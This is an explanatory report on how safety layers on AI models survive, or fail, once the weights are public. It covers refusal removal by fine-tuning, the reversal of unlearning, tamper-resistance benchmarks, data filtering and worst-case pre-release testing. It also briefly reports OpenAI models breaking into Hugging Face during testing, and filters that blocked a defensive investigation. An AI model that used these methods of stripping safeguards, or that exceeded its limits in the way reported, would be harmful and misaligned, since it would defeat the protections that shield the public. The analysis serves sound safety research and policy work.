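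Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check its slowdown and that the company alone decides when it is satisfied. It also points out that Fable 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading, so the products that mattered for sales arrived on time. The complaint about checking applies most clearly to the training delay, since only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training. Outsiders can see whether a new model has gone on general sale, but they can't see whether the filters have improved by then unless Anthropic lets someone else test them and publish the results.

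Amodei agrees that voluntary steps are not enough. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations, and regulators who can stop the training or release of a model that falls short. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the major developers already test before release and use outside testers. He worries that the tests may lack enforcement, and he wants Anthropic to explain how a law would provide it.

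An earlier proposal from Anthropic would have given the government much less power. According to Tech Trenches, which cites Politico, the company was promoting a draft bill in October under which only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would first have to show that the model threatened, in the very near future, to kill or badly hurt over 50 people or to cause losses above $1 billion. On the public evidence, the Amazon report would have fallen far short of that threshold, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale in June while Anthropic worked on the classifier.

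## What remains of safety filters once model weights are public?

Anthropic could repair the filters on Claude Fable 5 in under three weeks because it ran the new classifier on its own servers, between the model and every user. A developer that has published a model's weights could build the same classifier just as quickly, but couldn't make anyone who already has a copy of the model use it.

### The classifier and the refusals

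A person who runs the model on their own computer can leave the classifier off, so they need no jailbreak to get past it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters valuable to release but trivial to disable.

A model's refusal training remains in its released weights, but a little further training can undo it. According to Casper and colleagues, testers have consistently undone the best safety training within dozens of training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. OpenAI found the same weakness in its open-weight model gpt-oss when it tested for misuse before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% without lowering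 its general ability.

An attacker can stop the model from refusing with little further training, because the knowledge needed to answer is still in the weights.

Refusals can also weaken by accident when a model is fine-tuned on common, harmless datasets, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, produced the framework together. When a law firm trains a model to summarise contracts, for example, nothing in the training reinforces refusing, and the changes that improve the summaries can weaken the refusals.

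*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of the Hugging Face downloads it examined were of fine-tuned models, and another 16% were of models given more pre-training. People who download one of these may get weaker refusals than the original developer reported, and would have to repeat the safeguard tests on their version to find out.

### Monitoring, patches and withdrawal

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year because it could see what its customers were doing. When people run an open-weight model themselves, its publisher has no accounts to ban and no requests to read. The publisher can look for indirect signs, such as abuse of a similar model that it hosts or modified versions that people post publicly. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can monitor its customers, but they can move to another host or run the model themselves.

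Patches also become optional. Bengio and colleagues note that developers who build products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. If many products use the same model, one flaw can cause failures in all of them at about the same time.

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, but it could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote their review. Bengio and colleagues still consider takedowns by hosting sites a significant barrier for many casual malicious users.

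A developer's last chance to change its mind or correct problems is therefore before it publishes the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### How many modified models are in circulation?

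10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count of models whose safety training someone deliberately removed. Among models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, which are compressed to run more easily on ordinary computers.

The people who modify models are mostly different from those who repackage them. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. Taking down an original leaves the copies in place, because they are on other accounts and sometimes other sites. Even removing a major repackager may have limited effect. One account that had published 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the search, but 10a Labs reports that the models persist elsewhere.

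People also published about 338 new originals a month after new software automated much of the work in late 2025, up from about 89 a month before.

The harm these models do is harder to estimate. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use or recommend a modified model. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and for writing malicious software. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and the largest group overall was general chatbots. Together, the applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or about seven each on average, so most probably have few users.

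10a Labs used an AI model for the sorting and did not check its accuracy against human judgements. The count also covers only two public platforms and leaves out private exchanges. Many of the models are small, with 41% having between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and models of this size may have had little dangerous ability to begin with. Removal isn't always complete either. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study in which modified models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests.

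### What the filters still do

Many people use open-weight models only through an app or a company's help desk, and the company running the service decides which filters stay on. A bank, for example, has good reason to keep the model's refusals and add a classifier. Its customers can't remove either safeguard, so they would need a jailbreak to get past them, as they would with any closed service.

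Bengio and colleagues expect many people who download the weights to have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that publishing a classifier alongside the weights helps prevent accidental misuse, deters unsophisticated users and gives other developers something to build on. For example, a small firm that would never have trained its own classifier can use the published one for free.

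The argument from lack of skill is weaker than it looks, because one capable person can remove a model's refusals and post the result for everyone else to download. The largest models are still somewhat harder to misuse, because running or retraining them takes expensive hardware and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore think that misuse of leading open-weight models is mostly a concern with well-resourced groups. A classifier shipped with the model is also least likely to stop these groups.

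### Unlearning

Because refusals are easy to remove, some researchers try to remove the dangerous knowledge instead. Unlearning is further training, usually after pre-training, meant to make a model lose its knowledge of one subject and keep the rest.

One widely tested method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. Let h(x) stand for those numbers when the model reads a text x, and h₀(x) for the numbers that the original model would have computed. In outline, the algorithm minimises

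‖h(dangerous text) − r‖² + α × ‖h(harmless text) − h₀(harmless text)‖²

Here r is a random set of numbers, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term scrambles the model's processing of the dangerous subject, and the second keeps its processing of everything else close to the original.

Models that have undergone unlearning do badly on questions about the targeted subject, but the effect doesn't last. Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning obscures dangerous knowledge rather than removing it. They cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods. Bengio and colleagues, in their November 2025 update, report reversals with fewer than 100 examples. Ten examples on other subjects can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

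### Training a model to withstand tampering

Tamper-resistant training prepares the model for an attack. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates what an attacker would do, by fine-tuning the model for harm and measuring how harmful it becomes. The algorithm then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights, the developer is looking for the θ that minimises

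harm(attack(θ)) + λ × loss(θ)

The loss measures how badly the model does on ordinary text, and λ sets its weight. Without the second term, the algorithm could succeed by producing a model that is useless for everything.

Researchers who propose such defences often report that the defences hold for thousands of fine-tuning steps. According to Casper and colleagues, the best ones held for only several hundred when other people tested them. Those that lasted longer tended to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

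In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models. Five were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. The team used the weights those researchers had published, so a faulty reimplementation can't explain the results. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 settings for each kind. They then took the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general ability test by no more than 10%. This limit matters because a badly damaged model may agree to every request but be unable to help anyone do harm.

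The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1 and took into account how specific and convincing the answers were. All 21 models, including the five hardened ones, scored above 0.74 in their worst case.

The developers' results differ from the outside ones largely because attackers can choose their methods. A developer trains against a narrow range of simulated attacks, and an attacker can use one outside that range. As with jailbreaks, the attacker needs only one success among many tries. Failed tries might get the attacker's account banned on a closed service, but nobody else sees them on a private copy.

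### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also filter text on a dangerous subject out of the pre-training data. An attacker then has to teach the model that subject, because a handful of examples can't recover knowledge the model never learned.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on a larger scale than earlier open research. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all the text, and the others on filtered versions.

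The filter began with a list of terms typical of writing about biological threats. A program flagged each document that contained at least two of them, or 8.42% of the documents in the main collection. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, along with 9.36% of a smaller collection used in the last phase of training. A weaker version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the smaller collection and removed only 4.96% of that collection. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

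For safety, the researchers measured a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, using a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. A model could score 46% without knowing the subject by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

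On that harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but a form of unlearning called circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge even more. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading. The researchers acknowledge that removing so much text, much of it harmless, could have had effects that standard tests don't detect.

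### How much fine-tuning did the filtered models withstand?

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and the researchers estimate that these models withstood more than ten times as much tampering as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text instead did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

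Ten thousand steps is a lot for a research paper but not for a determined attacker. It took the researchers about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and they concede that someone who can manage 100 steps could almost certainly manage more. They expect finding suitable text to be the harder part. Their attack used an existing collection of 24,453 documents, which had cost more than $200,000 to make, along with its companion collections and the test questions. Truly dangerous material would probably be even harder to collect, though nobody has measured how the effort of collecting text relates to the damage it does.

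Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on how much the model helps beyond the text itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model. But human experts search better than beginners, and Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that knows a subject may likewise search better than one that doesn't. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

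For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. A company could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and store it in a separate database that the model could consult only when working for vetted customers. Someone who stole the weights would not get the database.

Casper and O'Brien led both the Deep Ignorance work and the later review, so the review's favourable view of filtering is not independent. One outside check, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), is much less favourable. It found that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one can vanish or even reverse in a short test of 293 steps. This doesn't show what would happen over 10,000 steps, but it supports the paper's more general argument that a model that lacks knowledge at release won't necessarily be slow to learn it.

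### Attempts to strengthen the filtering

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. They suspect that text resembling biology was enough to help the models guess.

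Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a different addition. They trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on text with most of the medical content removed, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed medical documents.

They then counted how much medical text a model had to read before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. These are the results for the largest models:

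| Safeguard | Medical text needed to catch up | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1× |
| Filtering, then RMU unlearning | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5× |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2× |
| Filtering plus suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4× |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion, which is encouraging if it continues. Suppression somewhat reduced performance on biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had very little effect on general text. But 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as twenty long books. The unfiltered model was also small and had not learned much medicine, so catching up with it was a modest goal, and the ratios are more informative than the totals.

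*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents from the training data also discards good text. A token-level filter hides only the unwanted words and lets the model learn from the rest.

Filtering training data also seems to work for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of human language and which developers usually release with open weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins made models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at tasks involving viruses without harming their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in the larger models.

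### Why did filtering do so little for gpt-oss?

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss looks like a counterexample. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company filtered hazardous content, especially on biosecurity, out of the pre-training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut this way. The two scored about the same on general tests, so o4-mini should have done better in biology if the cut had worked. But after OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

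OpenAI concluded that this filtering was not an easy way to make the model safer. It also found the result partly reassuring, because if halving the biology text made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much quickly by training the model on more of it.

The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI left more of the text in. Deep Ignorance removed nearly everything its list could catch, while OpenAI halved some of its datasets. Texts on the same subject repeat one another, so a model trained on half of them can still come across most of the facts. The comparison between o4-mini and gpt-oss is also less clean than the one in Deep Ignorance, where the models differed only in their data. The two are separate products, and other differences between them could have hidden an effect.

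Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filtering matter a lot, but that developers publish too little about them for anyone to compare results properly. They also suggest that larger models, which learn more from each example, may need more thorough filtering. Such models may work out missing facts from the text that remains. gpt-oss-120b is far larger than the Deep Ignorance models, so the success of filtering at 6.9 billion parameters may not carry over to it.

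Filtering training data has worked best when developers removed a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics within one. It has done little against offensive language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up these tendencies from almost any text, while scientific knowledge comes from a few documents that a developer can find and remove. In some earlier experiments, models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were easier to attack in certain ways.

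Cybersecurity is a particularly difficult case for filtering because the knowledge a model needs to attack a system overlaps heavily with what it needs to defend one or write good code. Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can separate the harmful knowledge from the useful knowledge as an open question. A developer who removed all of it would lose one of the main reasons people want the model. The developer may also discover filtering mistakes only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

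### Which layers survive publication?

| Layer | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Works, except against jailbreaks and harms it can't recognise | Works only if whoever runs the model keeps it on |
| Refusal training | Works, except against jailbreaks | Works until someone trains it away, on purpose or by accident |
| Monitoring and account bans | Work on the developer's own service | Lost to the developer, though a company that hosts the model can monitor its own customers |
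| Patches | Reach every user at once | Reach only those who choose to update |
| Withdrawal | Works | Doesn't work, though takedowns make copies harder to find |
| Unlearning | Can help, since users can't retrain the model freely | Fails after a small amount of further training |
| Tamper-resistant training | Mostly unnecessary while the weights stay secret | Slows an attacker, but every hardened model in TamperBench failed |
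| Filtered pre-training data | Works for missing knowledge, unless the prompt supplies it | Probably lasts longest, with the same exception, but results vary with the subject and the thoroughness of the filtering |

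## How does open release change what pre-release testing must do?

A developer can't repair or recall model weights once they are public, so the decision to publish them rests on what testers found beforehand. The developer of a closed service chooses its settings, but anyone can modify published weights, for example by removing the model's refusals or giving it extra training in hacking. Tests before an open release therefore have to cover these modified versions as well as the original. Developers of open-weight models have often reported how many unsafe requests their model refuses. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker won't be using.

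Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four groups, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with money and computing power comparable to the developer's. A closed service can exclude some of these groups, but published weights are available to all of them. Amateurs can also download versions that a skilled team has modified, so even a developer that worries mainly about amateurs should test what such a team could make.

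### Worst-case testing

In worst-case testing, the developer retrains its own model for misuse, as an attacker might, and measures how dangerous it becomes. It does this on its own computers and keeps the retrained version private. An ordinary capability evaluation also runs with the filters off, but it tests the model as the developer built it and doesn't measure how dangerous others could make it by modifying it.

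Testers have to assume a particular attacker, because someone with enough data and computing power can undo any safeguard. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, released in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker was a team that knew how to train models, could collect specialised data, and had a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

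According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the larger model up to High capability, the level below Critical, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

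To find out, Wallace and colleagues trained the model further on biology material, with access to a web browser, and on 264 security puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

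In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Much of its improvement came from no longer refusing.

The extra cybersecurity training raised scores on the professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and every model failed completely on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Most failures came from general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably not for an intruder who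 has to stay unnoticed.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

### How far to trust the result

The study shows what one capable team achieved with small training sets and basic tools. The team did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous work.

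Wallace and colleagues compared a worst-case version of gpt-oss, retrained for misuse, with the ordinary versions of rival open models. The comparison exaggerated how much danger gpt-oss would add, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model. It also understated how dangerous the rival models already in circulation could become if they were retrained too.

OpenAI asked outsiders to check the method while it could still be changed. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. One of them led to a fix to the protocol test, which had overestimated the models in an earlier version. The review was deliberately limited to suggestions that were feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not evaluate whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

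METR had also asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or explain the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can't compare the published scores with the thresholds. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions, but it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

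### What later open models can do

The finding on cybersecurity went out of date within a year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released with open weights in June 2026. On short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, AISI's older simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open models had been 6 to 10 months behind the frontier.

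GLM-5.2 was also cheaper: a full-length attempt on the network cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for either Claude model. Safeguards barely hindered the testing of the open models, and AISI thinks it probably underestimated their abilities slightly because it made no special effort to get their best performance. CAISI, its American counterpart, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were level with those of Opus 4.6, and that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks.

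A developer can't apply the conclusion about gpt-oss to a newer model. Wallace and colleagues found that models now a year old failed because they lacked general skill, and general skill has improved most since then.

### The gap between a safeguarded and a stripped model

Testing only the version with safeguards can also hide how quickly the danger is growing. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this in two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They defined a model's effective dangerous capability as

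knowledge × compliance

The safety gap is how much the product of a model's knowledge and compliance changes when someone removes its safeguards. Knowledge is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test about subjects relevant to weapons, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer.

In the Llama family, knowledge of biology rose from about 55% in the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, to about 85% in the largest, with 405 billion. With their safeguards, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. Without them, compliance reached as much as 95%. If those two compliance rates applied to both the smallest and the largest model, the arithmetic would look like this:

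| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 55% | 85% |
| Effective capability with safeguards | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Effective capability without safeguards | 0.52 | 0.81 |

A tester who looked only at the safeguarded models would see almost no difference between them. The gap between models with and without safeguards grows from about 0.5 to nearly 0.8 because larger models know more, and removing the safeguards leaves that knowledge in place. Qwen showed the same pattern.

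The measure is crude because it multiplies a model's score on harmless questions by how often it answers dangerous ones, and the model may be less competent at the dangerous ones. Removing the safeguards by retraining also lowered scores on ordinary questions by 10 to 30 points, although the loss was smaller in larger models and another removal method caused almost none. On the other hand, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so the smallest model's 55% may reflect very little knowledge. If so, the real difference between small and large models is bigger than the table shows.

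As of mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate before training how much more dangerous a model would be without its safeguards, because a model's size largely determines how dangerous a stripped version could be.

### Lower thresholds and three zones

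Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026. Their main recommendation is to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose a closed service stops 90% of attempts at some kind of misuse and an open model with its safeguards removed stops none. If people make the same number of attempts on each, the open model causes the same expected harm when each successful attempt does a tenth as much damage.

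The framework has no formula for how much lower the threshold should be. Under it, developers should weigh together the setting in which people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile retraining, and how well society can absorb the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish today could, under this approach, become acceptable later, for example after software companies have fixed the flaws it can find.

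The result of the judgment places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for stripped or maliciously retrained versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows reports of their effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take protective measures | Releases in stages, or restricts access to vetted researchers, approved users or its own service |
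| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line in a field such as biological threats or cyberattacks | Suspends or postpones the release |

If new evidence puts a published model in the red zone, its developer can't respond alone and has to rely on hosting platforms, defenders and others.

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply because its measures mostly work while the developer controls access, and a staged release that ends with a free download gives up that control. For a model that is tolerable only with restricted access, staging would just postpone the harm, so the model shouldn't reach the final stage unless something has changed, such as new evidence about the risk or better defences.

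### GLM-5.3 as a test case

On August 14, 2026, Z.AI began a staged release of GLM-5.3, saying it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Three months later, a framework by Tse and colleagues presented the release as an example of good practice, but Z.AI co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, so the praise isn't independent.

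Z.AI had good reason for caution. By its own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, the test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, as My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports.

Z.AI got this improvement by giving the base model underlying GLM-5.2 much more post-training, and the cyber skills improved faster than the company expected. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so a team with enough computing power and skill could in principle have done something similar. The gpt-oss study, by contrast, found that extra cyber training hardly helped. Z.AI trained on a far wider range of tasks and probably spent more than OpenAI's assumed attacker could, but its result suggests that a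 worst-case test can miss a good deal if the testers train on only a few hundred puzzles.

Two weeks was long enough for the vetted security partners to try the model and report surprises, but it gave defenders little time to fix flaws. Z.AI and Chinese security teams had used Z.AI's models to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 of these flaws were public at the announcement, and Z.AI was still notifying the affected projects about many of the others. Anyone who downloaded the weights at the end of August could start looking for the same flaws.

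Z.AI published the weights after about two weeks, according to ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. The licence requires some large companies that offer the model as a service to pass a security review by Z.AI. Those companies have reputations and income to protect, but a criminal group won't apply for a review. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable cyber models and have set no date for lifting that requirement.

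### What EU law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a developer must test for severe risks depends on the model, not on whether its weights are public. The law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest this. Open-weight developers are exempt from some documentation duties unless their model carries systemic risk. Tse and colleagues explain that developers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect their systems against intruders.

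A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can meet these duties. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the code makes some allowance for open weights. Because developers can hardly monitor misuse after an open-weight release, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

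Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) identifies a gap in this rule. Removing a model's refusals takes so little computing power that it falls below any such threshold, although it may be the most dangerous change anyone makes. The original developer can't prevent it, and only a worst-case test before release would reveal the risk. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for open models, but a training-compute threshold doesn't provide one.

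### Should developers publish the weights at all?

Both sides accept that publication is irreversible. Supporters of restriction infer that developers should wait when in doubt, since they can still release a closed model later. That inference is sound if waiting keeps the ability out of circulation, but weaker if a rival will publish an equivalent model in a few months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and concludes that progress in open models makes the dispute over restricting Anthropic's Mythos pointless. AISI instead regards the months before an equivalent open model appears as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. Four to seven months is useful to a large software company with a security team, but much less useful to a small hospital that installs updates once a year.

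Supporters of open release argue that most releases add little risk. Bengio and colleagues reported in January 2025 that broad agreement had formed around measuring marginal risk, the risk that a release adds or removes compared with existing alternatives. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to the Fable 5 bypass when it showed that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws.

The added risk that testers measure for an open model depends on what they compare it with. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refuses, which amounts to assuming that a closed model's filters fail completely. If those filters often hold, an open model with the same ability adds more risk than the comparison suggests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a non-profit, which found that the open model GLM-5.2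 was only months behind the closed Claude Opus 4.7 in cyber and biology tasks but refused none of the risky ones. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. An attacker whom Opus 4.7 refuses would gain a lot from the release of GLM-5.2, even if the two models have similar abilities.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that the weakness blamed on open weights also affects closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning. In a 2023 experiment, researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. They also removed the safeguards of the open-weight Llama 2 by fine-tuning it. Closed developers therefore have good reason to test what customers could do with fine-tuning, and closed models can't be assumed safe. But a company that runs a fine-tuning service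 can inspect the training data, cancel an account or shut the service down, which a publisher of weights can't do.

Gomes also argues that restriction moves risky activity out of sight. If people can't get an open model legitimately, they may use informal copies or providers in countries with little oversight. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs, so for much of the world a downloadable model is also the realistic way to avoid dependence on foreign companies. The evidence that restriction backfires is more indirect. Gomes cites the smuggling of banned AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. Neither shows how many people would have misused a model that its developer never published. He wants governments to build checks into AI chips, which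 could limit what people do with any model but would not work on the millions of chips already sold without them.

Open weights allow far more outside testing. AISI could study GLM-5.2 without asking Z.AI for access, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after the release. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's permission to publish a review of gpt-oss's tests, and saw only what the company sent. Researchers can also examine an open model's internals, which they can't do with a closed service. But outsiders may find a flaw only after the weights are public. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access before release, which would keep much of the benefit while the developer can still act on the findings.

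Defenders also gain from open models. Axios reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, filters on leading American models blocked requests for help with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Axios also reports that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Nobody has a reliable count of how often defenders or attackers use open models. The balance between benefit and harm also differs by subject, because defenders can fix software within days of learning about a flaw, while vaccinating a population against a new virus takes longer.

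### When small steps add up

People who accept marginal risk as the right measure still have to choose a baseline. Suppose a score of 80 on some test marks serious danger, the best open model scores 50, and every developer agrees to publish only models that beat the best open one by 5 points or less. After six such releases, an open model can score 80 without anyone breaking the rule, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

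Wallace and colleagues warned of this in their paper and recommended that developers consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk. In the example, an absolute limit of 75 would have stopped the sixth release. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend, which could also lead to a lower limit if society's defences have not kept up. Another remedy is to measure every new model against the open models available on a fixed date, so that releases after that date don't count as part of the background.

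An absolute limit is harder to enforce than a marginal one because the whole burden falls on the first developer to reach it. The sixth developer in the example would have to hold back a model that was no bigger a step than any of the five its competitors had already published. It has little reason to do so unless the others are bound by the same limit, and in July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when developers should publish advanced weights. One company could withhold a model as too dangerous while another published a comparable one after minimal testing.
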